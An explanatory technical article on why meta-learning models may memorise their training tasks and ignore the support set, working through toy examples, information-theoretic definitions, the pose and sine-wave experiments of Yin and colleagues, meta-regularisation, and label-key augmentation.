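# Why overparameterised models may learn the direct solution instead of learning from context: memorisation in meta-learning

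## Two ways to fit the same training tasks, and the argument about which one training picks

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", trains a single machine learning model on many small tasks so that it can later learn a new task from a few examples. A typical task is to tell five unfamiliar handwritten characters apart after seeing one labelled drawing of each. In *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) describe two levels of learning, in which the model learns rapidly within each task, guided by knowledge it builds up slowly across tasks.

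Every task has a *support set*, the few labelled examples supplied with the task, and a *query*, the new input whose answer the model must predict. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang call the two together an episode in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020). A model trains on *meta-training* tasks, and new *meta-test* tasks measure its ability to adapt. Much of the discussion below goes back to *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019), in which Yin, Tucker and colleagues say "task training data" where most people now say "support set". In symbols, D is the support set, x\* the query, y\* its true answer, ŷ\* the model's prediction and θ the trained weights.

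Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks so that it will learn a general procedure for using a support set. But sometimes a model can solve every training task without the support set, and a model that does this has not learned how to use the support set of a new task.

### Four characters

In a small example with four handwritten characters, alpha and gamma always have the label 0, and beta and delta always have the label 1. Each task contains a labelled drawing of one character from each label, followed by a new drawing of one of those two characters as the query. There are four possible pairs and two possible queries for each pair, so there are eight kinds of task.

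A lookup table that maps each query character to a stored label scores 100% on these training tasks without using the support set. This is a *direct solution*, a function that predicts the answer from the query and the trained weights alone.

The other way, which also scores 100%, is to find the support drawing that matches the query and copy its label. This is a *context-using strategy* (or meta-strategy), a procedure that works out the task from the supplied examples and then answers the query. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) presents a network built on this matching rule. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the support labels, ŷ = Σ a(x̂, xᵢ) yᵢ, where the weight a(x̂, xᵢ) is large when the query x̂ resembles the support example xᵢ. If only one support example matches, the sum reduces to copying its label.

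If we bring in two new characters and toss a coin to decide which of them is 0, the table has no entry for either one, so it scores 50%, which is chance. The copying rule works for any characters it can tell apart, and still scores 100%.

If we return to the original four but also toss the coin in every training task, alpha is 0 in half of its tasks and 1 in the other half. No fixed entry for alpha can be right more than half the time, so the table drops to 50% in training as well, while the copying rule stays at 100%.

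Yin and colleagues call tasks of this second sort *mutually exclusive*. These tasks assign conflicting answers to the same input, so no single function of the query fits them all. Rajendran and colleagues give the example of one task that labels dogs 0 and cats 1, and another that labels cats 0 and dogs 1. The fixed-label version of the four-character game is non-mutually-exclusive, and the table survives training only in that version. In 2016, three years before Yin and colleagues formally defined the problem, Santoro and colleagues were shuffling labels between tasks to stop their network from "slowly learning sample-class bindings in its weights".

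### How much the support set can add

Information theory makes the difference between the two versions exact. The entropy of a label measures how uncertain it is: 0 bits if it is certain, 1 bit if it is a fair coin toss. The *conditional entropy* H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty left in Y once X is known. The *conditional mutual information* I(X; Y | Z) is the amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z. For the support set this gives

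I(y\*; D | x\*) = H(y\* | x\*) − H(y\* | x\*, D).

The rest of the argument uses two standard facts from Scarlett (2025), *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of university notes on information theory: entropy is never negative, and extra information never raises it on average. With fixed labels, the query determines the answer, so the first term on the right is 0. The second term cannot be larger than the first or less than 0, so it is also 0. The support set therefore adds no information about the answer beyond what the query gives, and no model can use it to make better training predictions than the table. With reshuffled labels, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, and only the support set provides that bit.

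This is a fact about the tasks. Yin and colleagues define *complete memorisation* with a similar formula about the model, replacing the true answer with the prediction: I(ŷ\*; D | x\*, θ) = 0. Given the query and the weights, the prediction does not depend on the support set. Memorisation does harm when the support set carries much more information about the true answer than the model uses. For the table on new characters, the support set carries 1 bit and the model uses 0 bits.

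On the fixed-label training tasks, the copying rule also has zero mutual information with the support set, because the label it copies for alpha is always 0. The definition therefore can't distinguish the two strategies on these tasks, and an experimenter has to test them with support sets that never occurred in training.

Research on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, does just that. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained on sequences of eight labelled drawings followed by a query. The drawings came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, and each character kept its label throughout training. In many of the sequences the query's character appeared three times among the eight, so either strategy would do. They then ran two separate tests:

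- For *in-context learning*, which means answering from information in the current input with no change to the weights, they used characters the model had never seen and assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence. Chance was 1/2.
- For *in-weights learning*, which means answering from associations stored in the weights during training, they used familiar characters and left the query's character out of the context. Chance was about 1/1,600.

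*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) still uses the same two tests, applied to pairs of tokens. In one test every token is rare and the answer is in the context, and in the other every token is common and the answer is missing from the context.

The context need not be labelled examples. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) count following an instruction as in-context learning. A model can fit its training tasks without using the instruction, just as the table does without using the support set.

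### The argument in five steps

A model is *overparameterised* when it has enough parameters to fit its training set in many different ways. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, a survey, points out that most of those ways generalise badly, and yet gradient training tends to reach ones that generalise well. The tendency of a training procedure to reach some of the fitting solutions and not others is its *implicit bias*. With these two terms the argument runs:

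1. The model can express both the direct solution and a context-using strategy.
2. Training loss does not separate them, because both fit the training tasks.
3. The choice therefore falls to implicit bias.
4. That bias favours the direct solution.
5. The trained model then fails on tasks that need the support set.

Step 1 depends on the architecture, and experimenters sometimes have to design the model to allow it. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a study of very small transformers, adds a block of ordinary neurons after the attention layer to make in-weights learning possible.

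A model with two weights illustrates step 3. Write the labels as −1 and +1, and suppose the network already computes two signals: t, the stored label of the query character, and c, the label copied from the support set. The prediction is w₁t + w₂c. On fixed-label tasks t and c are always equal and correct, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 give zero loss. The weights (1, 0) use only the stored label, (0, 1) use only the copied label, and infinitely many mixtures lie between them. For linear models like this one, Vardi's survey gives the known result that gradient flow (gradient descent with vanishingly small steps) ends at the fitting solution closest to where it started. Training from (0, 0) therefore ends at (½, ½), while weights that start at (1, 0) never move because they already fit. If the stored-label signal is three times as strong, so that the prediction is 3w₁t + w₂c, training from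 zero ends at (0.3, 0.1). The stored label then supplies nine tenths of the output and determines the sign of the prediction whenever the two signals disagree.

The loss is zero in all three cases, but the starting point and the scale of the signals differ. This fits a more general remark in *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) that parameterisation and training dynamics both bias which predictor training produces.

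Researchers disagree about how much of this preference comes from gradient descent. The "volume hypothesis" holds that any reasonable method of finding weights that fit would generalise about as well, because settings that generalise well take up most of the space of settings that fit. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) tests this mathematically on matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for a neural network, by comparing gradient descent with drawing random weights until some fit. Random drawing generalises worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than chance, but improves as the network gets deeper, until it generalises perfectly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses the term "soft inductive bias" for any preference among solutions that fit equally well, and notes that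 the architecture can create one. Step 3 still holds if "implicit bias" covers the whole training set-up and not just the optimiser, but it is then harder to know what to change when the preference is a bad one.

Step 2 is questionable. It is easy to build a toy problem in which both strategies fit the training tasks equally well, but exact ties are probably uncommon elsewhere, and one strategy may fit slightly better. In Yin and colleagues' pose-prediction experiments, for instance, the runs that memorised had lower training error than the runs that adapted.

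*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect this. Its model blends two predictors, one that sees only the query and one that can output only a mixture of the labels in the context. For each input, it gives more weight to whichever has the lower expected error. The query-only predictor improves with every further training example of that input, but the context-only predictor's error cannot fall below a certain level if the context contains irrelevant labels. Given enough data and nearly noise-free labels, the direct solution is then the better predictor on the training distribution. Step 5 can still follow, but the loss determines which solution training picks, and implicit bias has little to do with it. Where the two predictors could do equally well, the researchers found cases in which in-context learning persisted and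 cases in which both abilities were present, so training does not always pick the direct solution when the two are tied.

The remaining step, step 4, is an empirical claim, and the argument depends on it most. The usual reason given for it is simplicity. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) calls learning one function for all the tasks the "simplest way" to solve them. Yin and colleagues instead consider the memorising model more *complex*, because its weights must contain everything needed to answer without using the support set.

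The four-character game suggests that both can be right, for different numbers of characters. The table needs one bit per character, while the copying rule needs a mechanism for comparing drawings, whose size does not grow with the number of characters. Four bits is surely smaller than that mechanism, but the table for all of Omniglot would need 1,623 bits, and it is much less obvious which is smaller then. Gradient descent also does not always reach the solution with the shortest description first. The small transformers in *Softmax ≥ Linear* behave roughly as this would predict. In-context learning appeared and then faded when training used 4, 8 or 16 different sets of classes, and it was more persistent with 512 or 2,048 sets.

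The failure in step 5 shows up only on new tasks. The table still handles new drawings of alpha well, so testing it on held-out drawings from the old tasks would not reveal the problem. Even on new tasks, performance doesn't always fall to chance. Yin and colleagues imagine a system that recommends prescriptions, where each patient is a task and the patient's medical history is the support set. A system that had memorised its training patients would ignore a new patient's history and go by symptoms alone. It would do no better than an ordinary model trained on everyone's pooled data, which may be tolerable on average but quite wrong for a particular patient.

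Lampinen and colleagues say that models able to memorise "often" fail to learn to adapt. "Often" seems right, because Rajendran and colleagues found an exception. They split the Omniglot characters into fixed groups of five whose labels never changed, so a direct solution was available throughout. They trained with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which learns starting weights that a few gradient steps on the support set can adapt to a new task. With early stopping, their models still reached 98% accuracy on characters they had never seen.

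## Predicting the pose of objects: the experiments of Yin and colleagues

The Omniglot models that Rajendran and colleagues trained could have memorised their tasks but did not. A year earlier, Yin and colleagues had found models that did memorise their tasks in three settings: predicting which way an object is turned, fitting sine waves, and classifying images with fixed labels. The object task is the most realistic of the three, and it is easy to see what a model must store to solve it without using the support set.

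### Fifty objects, each with its own zero

The images come from Pascal3D, a dataset with 3D models of aeroplanes, sofas, TV monitors and other everyday things. Yin and colleagues used 65 objects from ten classes, picking 50 at random for meta-training and keeping the other 15 for meta-testing. They left out bottles and trains because they are symmetric, and a picture of a symmetric object may not show which way it faces. They then used a physics simulator to render each object on a table at random rotations, as grey-scale images of 128 by 128 pixels.

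Yin and colleagues also gave each object a random *canonical pose*, the rotation that counts as zero, and kept it the same whenever the object appeared. The label of an image is the object's rotation relative to its canonical pose, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, so one unit is 36 degrees if the range covers a full turn. The image doesn't show which rotation counts as zero. A sofa at zero may face the camera or the wall, depending on the sofa. Each task has one object, with 15 labelled images as the support set and 15 more as queries.

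Write v for the rotation visible in an image, measured from the camera, and c for the object's canonical pose. The label is then y = v − c, wrapped round to stay within one turn. Two procedures give the right answer on the training objects:

- The direct solution recognises the object, takes its c from the weights, and subtracts it from the visible rotation.
- The context-using strategy works out c from the support set. Each support image gives an estimate vᵢ − yᵢ, and the average of the fifteen estimates takes the place of the stored value.

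Both procedures need a network that can infer v from an image. The direct solution also needs to distinguish 50 objects and store an angle for each, which is easy for an image network. For a new object, however, the weights contain no c, and the network cannot infer it from an unlabelled image. Yin and colleagues compare the memorising model to a student who can skip class because they remember every type of homework problem, but who gets stuck when a new type comes up.

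### How MAML and conditional neural processes adapt

Yin and colleagues tested two meta-learning methods that use the support set in very different ways.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, which has two nested loops. The inner loop starts from shared weights θ and takes one or more gradient steps on the support set. With a single step of size α, the weights for the task are

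φ = θ − α ∇L(θ, D).

The outer loop measures the loss of φ on the queries and adjusts θ to reduce that loss across many tasks. Training therefore evaluates θ only by how well the model performs after the inner step.

Suppose θ contains the 50 canonical poses. The predictions on the support images are right before any adaptation, so their loss and its gradient are near zero, and the inner loop leaves φ almost equal to θ. The query predictions are also right, so the outer loop has nothing left to improve. MAML can therefore converge to this solution even though it takes a gradient step on every support set.

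On a new object, a memorising MAML model has a large support loss, so its weights do change. But training has never shaped θ so that a few gradient steps would correct the model's predictions for an object with an unfamiliar zero orientation.

A *conditional neural process* (CNP) takes no gradient steps on a new task. Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, describe a network h that turns each support pair into a vector, an average of those vectors, and a second network g that predicts from the query and the average:

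rᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ),  r = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K,  ŷ\* = g(x\*, r).

For regression, g gives a mean and a variance instead of a single number. Everything the model can use about the task passes through r. A CNP memorises if the output of g does not depend on r, or if h produces the same r for every support set. Its weights stay fixed on a new task, so it cannot correct this. Memorisation should therefore hurt a CNP more than MAML.

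### The formal definition

The condition for complete memorisation is, as before,

I(ŷ\*; D | x\*, θ) = 0, or equivalently q(ŷ\* | x\*, θ, D) = q(ŷ\* | x\*, θ),

where q is the distribution of the model's predictions. In practical terms, one could swap the support set for any other that might accompany the same query, and the prediction would stay the same.

Memorisation does harm when the support set offers much more information than the model uses:

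I(y\*; D | x\*) ≫ I(ŷ\*; D | x\*, θ).

The comparison has to cover the tasks the model will be used for. For the 50 training objects, the support set adds almost no information, because the picture identifies the object and the object determines the canonical pose. For a new object, the support set is the only source of information about that pose. Specifying the pose to a tenth of a turn takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a memorising model uses none of this information.

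### Errors on new objects

On the 15 test objects, the CNP had a mean squared error of 8.48, with a standard deviation of 0.12 over five runs. If the angles are uniform between 0 and 10, always answering 5 gives an error of 100/12, or about 8.3, so the fifteen labelled pictures of each object did not improve the CNP's predictions. Using the canonical pose of a random training object would give a much higher error of 16.7, so the CNP's answers on new objects probably stayed near the middle of the range.

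MAML had a lower error, 5.39, but its standard deviation was 1.31, so some runs were much better than others. For comparison, Yin and colleagues also trained one network on all the objects together and then fine-tuned it on each new support set. Its error was 7.33 (0.35).

The square root of 5.39 is 2.3 units, or 84 degrees if ten units make a full turn. Part of that error may come from the scoring, because two nearly identical rotations on either side of zero have labels close to 0 and 10, which squared error treats as far apart. Gao, Ziesche and colleagues (2022), in *What Matters For Meta-Learning Vision Regression Tasks?*, concluded that earlier results of this kind were misleading because of a poor loss function and too few training tasks. In their experiments CNPs beat MAML on most tasks, so MAML's lead here should not count as a general result.

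### Sine waves with the amplitude in the input

The second task adapts an experiment by Finn and colleagues in which each task is a sine wave with its own amplitude and phase. They compared MAML with an "oracle", a network that received the true amplitude and phase as extra inputs, to see how well a model could do. Yin and colleagues used a similar extra input to make memorisation possible.

In Yin and colleagues' version of the sine regression task, only the amplitude A varies. During training it takes one of 20 equally spaced values between 0.1 and 4, and the model must predict y, which is A sin(u) plus a little noise. The input contains u and a row of 20 digits, all zero except for a 1 that marks the amplitude. This code lets a network get the amplitude from the query alone. Both MAML and the CNP solved the task easily when the code was left out. At test time, the amplitude can be any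 value in the range and the code is random, so only the support set carries information about the amplitude.

MAML's error was 0.46 (0.04) with five support points and 0.13 (0.01) with ten. The CNP's error was 0.91 (0.10) with five and 0.92 (0.05) with ten. A model that always used the average amplitude would score about 0.7, and one that relied fully on the random code would score about 1.4. The five extra points reduced MAML's error by almost three quarters but didn't reduce the CNP's, as one would expect given that MAML takes gradient steps on new data and the CNP does not.

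The test is harsher than the pose task because it makes the code, which was reliable in training, misleading. In the pose task, the picture of a new object leaves out the canonical pose, but nothing misleads the model.

### Fixed labels, and accuracy before adaptation

For image classification, Yin and colleagues gave every class a fixed label between 1 and N. They then built each task by drawing one class for each label, as in the fixed-label version of the four-character game.

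With fixed labels, MAML reached 7.8% (0.2) accuracy on new Omniglot characters when given 20 labels and one support drawing per label ("20-way 1-shot"), where chance is 5%. Finn and colleagues had reported 95.8% for MAML on the same task with the standard shuffled labels. On MiniImagenet, a set of photographs from 100 classes, MAML reached 26.3% (0.7) with fixed labels and 48.7% with shuffled labels in the 5-way 1-shot task, where chance is 20%.

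Low accuracy on new classes could have many causes, so Yin and colleagues tested for memorisation by measuring accuracy *before adaptation*. They ran MAML's starting weights θ on training queries without first taking a gradient step on the support set. High accuracy would mean that the weights already stored the labels. The weights scored 99.2% on 1-shot Omniglot and 99.4% on 1-shot MiniImagenet, which is strong evidence of memorisation.

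The 5-shot results are less clear. On Omniglot, accuracy before adaptation averaged 45.1% with a standard deviation of 38.9, and test accuracy averaged 50.7% with a standard deviation of 22.9. These large spreads suggest that some runs memorised and others did not. On 5-shot MiniImagenet, accuracy before adaptation was 21.0%, close to chance, yet MAML reached only 41.6% on new classes. Complete memorisation can't explain that shortfall. A model can also use the support set on its training tasks in a way that does not carry over to new ones, which Rajendran and colleagues call learner overfitting.

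The measure could also miss some memorisation, because the starting weights might perform at chance and still contain every training answer in a form that one gradient step could recover. Swapping the support set, as the formal definition suggests, would be a more direct test and would also work for CNPs.

### Limiting what the query and the weights can supply

A prediction can draw on the query, the weights and the support set. Yin and colleagues wanted to make the model use the support set more, but maximising I(ŷ\*; D | x\*, θ) directly would mean averaging predictions over all possible support sets, which is impractical. Instead, they limited the information from the query and the weights, so that the model must get the rest from the support set to predict well. They call this method *meta-regularisation*, and it has two versions.

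#### A penalty on activations

In this version, an encoder turns the query x\* into a noisy code z\*, and the rest of the network predicts from z\* and the support set. The aim is to show that the prediction ŷ\* depends strongly on the support set D for a given code, meaning that I(ŷ\*; D | z\*, θ) is large.

1. The prediction depends on x\* only through z\* and D. Adding x\* to D therefore adds nothing, and I(ŷ\*; D | z\*, θ) = I(ŷ\*; x\*, D | z\*, θ). Dropping D from the right side can only lower it, which leaves I(ŷ\*; x\* | z\*, θ) as a lower bound. This can be above zero because the query and the support images show the same object.
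2. The chain rule for mutual information gives I(ŷ\*; x\* | z\*, θ) ≥ I(ŷ\*; x\* | θ) − I(x\*; z\* | θ).
3. The last term is never larger than the average of D_KL(q(z\* | x\*, θ) ‖ r(z\*)), for any fixed distribution r. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* D_KL measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same.

Together these give

I(ŷ\*; D | z\*, θ) ≥ I(ŷ\*; x\* | θ) − E[D_KL(q(z\* | x\*, θ) ‖ r(z\*))].

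(In a workshop version, Yin and colleagues also condition the first term on the right on D. The right side can then never rise above zero, so that form of the bound is empty.)

For training, they replace the first term on the right with the usual goal of predicting the labels well. The loss becomes the prediction error plus β times the KL divergence, with a standard normal distribution as r. The weight β sets how strongly the loss penalises each unit of information in the code.

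This worked well on the sine waves, where the CNP's error with five points fell from 0.91 to 0.10. On the pose task, whether the model memorised or adapted depended on the learning rate. Yin and colleagues suspect that the encoder can solve the task by itself by recognising the object, subtracting the canonical pose stored in its weights, and putting only the answer into z\*. An answer accurate to a tenth of a turn needs about 3.3 bits. An adapting model has to pass on the visible rotation, which needs just as many bits for the same accuracy. The penalty is then about the same for both solutions, so it does little to favour adaptation.

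#### A penalty on weights

The second version charges for information in the weights instead. Each penalised weight becomes a normal distribution with a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ, and training draws a fresh value from it each time. The penalty is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution, which for a single weight is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A weight that is pure noise, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, incurs no penalty. Storing anything reliably in a weight requires moving its mean away from zero or reducing its noise, and either change increases the penalty. An encoder that puts only the finished answer into z\* no longer avoids the penalty, because its weights must store the 50 canonical poses.

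The formal justification for the KL penalty resembles step 3 above. Let M be all the meta-training data. The information that the weights θ contain about the labels and support sets of the training tasks, beyond what the query images give, is the average of log [q(θ | M) / q(θ | x\*₁, …, x\*_N)]. Replacing the denominator with any fixed distribution cannot lower this average, so the KL penalty is an upper bound on the stored information.

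Yin and colleagues stress that the penalty should cover only weights that play no part in adaptation. In both MAML and the CNP, it applies to the image encoder. MAML's inner loop does not update this encoder, only the later layers, which are not penalised. The model can then still have a complicated procedure for using the support set, but the penalty discourages it from storing answers outside that procedure.

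### Why ordinary regularisation was not enough

Weight decay, the usual remedy for overfitting, penalises large weights everywhere in the network. It helped the CNP a little, but much less than the selective penalty did. These are the errors that Yin and colleagues report for the pose task, from worst to best:

| Method | Mean squared error on new objects (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| CNP | 8.48 (0.12) |
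| CNP, KL penalty on all weights | 7.73 (0.82) |
| Joint training, then fine-tuning | 7.33 (0.35) |
| CNP, weight decay | 6.86 (0.27) |
| Joint training, then fine-tuning, weight decay | 6.16 (0.12) |
| MAML | 5.39 (1.31) |
| CNP, meta-regularisation on weights | 2.89 (0.18) |
| MAML, meta-regularisation on weights | 2.26 (0.09) |

The method in the second row, Bayes by Backprop, also makes the weights random and penalises their KL divergence, but it does so for the whole network. Nearly the same penalty reduced the error to 2.89 when it covered only the encoder. Where the penalty applied probably mattered more than its mathematical form.

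One reason, according to Yao, Huang and colleagues (2020) in *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation*, is that standard regularisers such as weight decay also restrict how flexibly the model can adapt in the inner loop. The size of a weight is also a poor guide to how much information it contains, since a later layer can amplify a small signal. Weight decay may even have harmed the MAML baseline, since Rajendran and colleagues reduced the baseline's error to 3.74 by removing weight decay.

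Meta-regularisation also made MAML's results more consistent, reducing their standard deviation from 1.31 to 0.09. The regularisation coefficient β still needs tuning. Yin and colleagues tried powers of ten from 10⁻⁶ to 1 and found that test error was high at both ends. The model memorised when β was very low, and when β was very high its weights could not retain even the general skills that could be learned from the training tasks.

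### What the PAC-Bayes bound adds

The argument so far says that the weight penalty should discourage memorisation. Yin and colleagues also wanted a reason to expect lower error on new tasks, and for MAML they derived one from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how far the test error of a model with random weights can exceed its training error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + (√(1/(2(K−1))) + √(1/(2(n−1)))) · √(D_KL + ln(n(K+1)/δ)).

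Here n is the number of training tasks, K is the number of queries per task, and D_KL is the divergence between the distribution of the weights and a distribution fixed in advance. The test error is the average error on *new tasks*, not on new images of old objects. For small D_KL, the last square root is roughly a constant plus a multiple of D_KL. Minimising the right side then amounts to minimising the regularised objective, which is the training error plus β times the divergence.

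The bound explains the form of the penalty, but its numerical values are of little use for the pose task. With n = 50, K = 15 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 0.29 and the logarithm is 9.7. For a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the permitted gap is 0.90 even when the weights contain no information. Once D_KL reaches about 2.2 nats, or 3.2 bits, the gap passes 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. That is roughly the information needed to store one object's canonical pose to the nearest tenth of a turn. The evidence that meta-regularisation works on the pose task therefore comes from the measured errors.

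### Later runs of the same tasks

With fixed labels, meta-regularisation raised MAML's accuracy on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot from 7.8% to 83.3% (0.8), while accuracy before adaptation fell to chance, 5.0%. On 5-way 1-shot MiniImagenet, test accuracy rose from 26.3% to 43.6% (0.6). These gains are large, but every result is still below what MAML achieves with shuffled labels.

Yao and colleagues later ran the fixed-label and pose tasks again, following the set-up of Yin and colleagues, and plain MAML did much better:

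| Accuracy on new classes | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | MiniImagenet, 5-way 1-shot | MiniImagenet, 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, shuffled labels (Finn and colleagues) | 95.8% | 98.9% | 48.7% | 63.1% |
| MAML, fixed labels (Yin and colleagues) | 7.8% | 50.7% | 26.3% | 41.6% |
| Meta-regularised MAML, fixed labels (Yin and colleagues) | 83.3% | 94.1% | 43.6% | 53.8% |
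| MAML, fixed labels (Yao and colleagues) | 87.4% | 93.5% | 32.9% | 52.0% |
| Meta-regularised MAML, fixed labels (Yao and colleagues) | 89.3% | 96.7% | 35.0% | 54.4% |

On the pose task with 15 support images, Yao and colleagues measured an error of 2.41 for plain MAML and 2.28 for the meta-regularised version. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty of either figure. *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning* (2023) gives 2.50 for plain MAML on what appears to be the same task. All three errors are close to the 2.26 that Yin and colleagues obtained only with meta-regularisation.

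Yao and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Differences in learning rate, weight decay or stopping time could account for it, since Yin and colleagues had found that small changes in training could determine whether a model memorised or learned from context. Which layers adapt also matters a great deal. ANIL, a variant of MAML that adapts only the last layer, had an error of 6.51 in the same experiments.

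The original observation still holds, because starting weights that classify 99% of training queries without the support set have certainly stored the answers. But the later runs count against the view that a model will memorise whenever it can. The same kind of data, with a direct solution available throughout, gave 7.8% in one laboratory and 87.4% in another.

### Memorising runs had lower training error

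The five-step argument assumes that memorising and adapting reach the same training loss, but in the pose experiments they did not. Yin and colleagues describe some runs that ended with the model memorising and others that ended with it adapting, and the memorising runs had lower training error. Among runs with the activation penalty, those with lower training loss had higher error on new objects, but this relationship reversed with the weight penalty.

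Memorisation can fit the training tasks better than adaptation because an adapting model has an extra source of error. Suppose a network reads the visible rotation from any picture with an independent error of variance s², and that angles don't wrap around at zero. A memorising model that has learned the canonical poses exactly has only the error from reading the query, so its mean squared error is s². An adapting model must also estimate the canonical pose from 15 support pictures. Averaging the 15 estimates perfectly still adds a variance of s²/15, so its total error is about 1.07 s², 7% more than the memorising model's. A few gradient steps will usually be less accurate than a perfect average, so the real gap is probably larger.

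Gradient descent can therefore reach the direct solution here just by continuing to reduce the loss, without any special bias towards it. The puzzle is why some unregularised runs stopped at the adapting solution, where the loss was higher. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to random starting weights and the randomness of gradient steps. Implicit bias may still matter in these experiments, but mainly in explaining the runs that did not memorise.

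The calculation also suggests that the gap between the two strategies shrinks with larger support sets. With 150 pictures it would be 0.7%, close to the tie that the argument assumes.

### Is the memorising model simpler or more complex?

Yin and colleagues consider the memorising model more complex than one that adapts, contrary to the view in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*. Their method depends on this assumption, because penalising information in the weights would not push training towards adaptation if the memorising model did not need more of it.

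The success of the weight penalty supports the idea that the adapting solution is simpler than the memorising one, but only for the part of the network that the penalty covers. The penalty limits information in the encoder but not in the parts that process the support set, so it leaves out much of what an adapting model needs and a memorising model can do without. When Yin and colleagues applied a KL penalty to *all* the CNP's weights, the error stayed at 7.73. The adapting solution may not be simpler when the whole network is counted, or the broader penalty may have damaged adaptation before it could prevent memorisation. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

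We can explain why the unregularised models memorised without assuming that memorisation is simpler. Yin and colleagues say that the memorising model has lower loss and higher complexity. If so, ordinary training favours memorisation because it minimises only the loss. Adding β times the complexity to the loss can give the memorising model the higher total, and their regulariser seems to work this way. Later experiments on regression and urn tasks directly measure this tradeoff between loss and complexity.

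If this explanation is right, the number of training objects should matter, as the number of characters did for the lookup table. Fifty objects are easy to memorise, and Gao and colleagues' criticism that earlier experiments used too few training tasks may apply here.

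## Changing the labels so that no single function fits every task

Meta-regularisation leaves the training tasks unchanged and penalises the model for storing their answers. Rajendran and colleagues instead changed the tasks so that stored answers would be wrong. Shuffling labels already does this in image classification, but Yin and colleagues had pointed out that shuffling doesn't suit every problem. A rotation angle, for instance, has no classes to shuffle. Rajendran and colleagues found a version that works for angles. They also measured how much of the benefit of shuffling comes from preventing memorisation, and found that it depends on the dataset and the method.

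### Memorisation overfitting and learner overfitting

Rajendran and colleagues call it *memorisation overfitting* when a model ignores the support set, and *learner overfitting* when a model uses the support set in a way that works only on the training tasks.

Suppose one training task always contains the same five classes, a parrot and four kinds of furniture. A model could identify the parrot by matching the bright colours of the query to those of a support image. This is not complete memorisation, because the model uses the support set, but matching colours will not help much in telling five kinds of parrot apart. This kind of learner overfitting can still occur when the labels are shuffled, because conflicting labels rule out the direct solution but not a narrow way of using the support set.

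With MAML, accuracy before adaptation again helps tell the two failures apart. Rajendran and colleagues show two MiniImagenet runs with fixed labels that differed only in random seed, and both did badly on new classes. In one run, training accuracy was high before adaptation, so the starting weights already encoded the answers. In the other, accuracy rose noticeably with adaptation, so the model was using the support set.

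Both runs used the same data, architecture and loss. Fixed labels therefore made the direct solution available, but whether the model adopted it depended on chance events in training. This weakens step 4 of the five-step argument, since a bias that a change of seed can overturn is at most a tendency. A low score on new classes is also poor evidence of memorisation, and an average over several runs may mix two different failures. Two runs are too few to show how common each failure is.

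### A random key for each task

Ordinary data augmentation changes the input and keeps the label, because a rotated picture of a dog still shows a dog. Rajendran and colleagues instead keep the image and change the label to y′ = g(ε, y), where ε is a random value that they draw for each task and apply to both the support set and the query. They compare ε to an encryption key. The model receives the support images with their encrypted labels and has to infer the key before it can predict the query's encrypted label.

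Their term for such a change is *CE-increasing*, because it raises the conditional entropy of the label given the input. Rotating the images is *CE-preserving*, since it leaves the label as predictable as before. Their theorem gives the size of the increase:

H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(ε).

The key ε must be independent of the input x and the label y, and each pair (x, y′) must come from only one combination of ε, x and y.

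By the chain rule, H(Y | X) = H(X, Y) − H(X), and the same holds for Y′. Each pair (x, y′) comes from only one combination of ε, x and y, so its probability is p(ε) p(x, y), because ε is independent of X and Y together. Averaging −log p on both sides gives H(X, Y′) = H(ε) + H(X, Y), and subtracting H(X) from both sides gives the theorem.

In a task with five classes whose labels are normally fixed, H(Y | X) = 0. The key can be a cyclic shift that adds 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 to every label and starts again at 1 after 5. If an image's label changes from 3 to 5, the shift must have been 2, so the theorem applies and the label's conditional entropy rises from 0 to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Without the support set, a model can then reach at most 20% accuracy.

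Few-shot benchmarks normally use a full random permutation of the labels, and the theorem does not apply to a single label permuted this way. Five labels have 120 permutations, so the key contains log₂ 120 = 6.91 bits, but a single label with five possible values can have at most 2.32 bits of entropy. One old label and its new label do not identify the permutation, since 24 different permutations turn a 3 into a 5. The theorem does apply to all five labels of a task taken together, because the five old labels and the five new ones identify the permutation. Rajendran and colleagues justify permutations separately, by arguing that a random permutation makes every label equally likely, which gives the highest possible entropy.

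The theorem also fails when the original labels are too uncertain given the input. If an input is equally likely to have either of two labels, the label's entropy is already at its maximum of 1 bit, and no key can raise it. In the five-class example, an image whose original label could be 3 or 4 could reach label 5 by a shift of 2 or 1, so the image and its new label no longer determine the shift. Rajendran and colleagues do not consider this much of a problem in practice, because most datasets give each input exactly one label.

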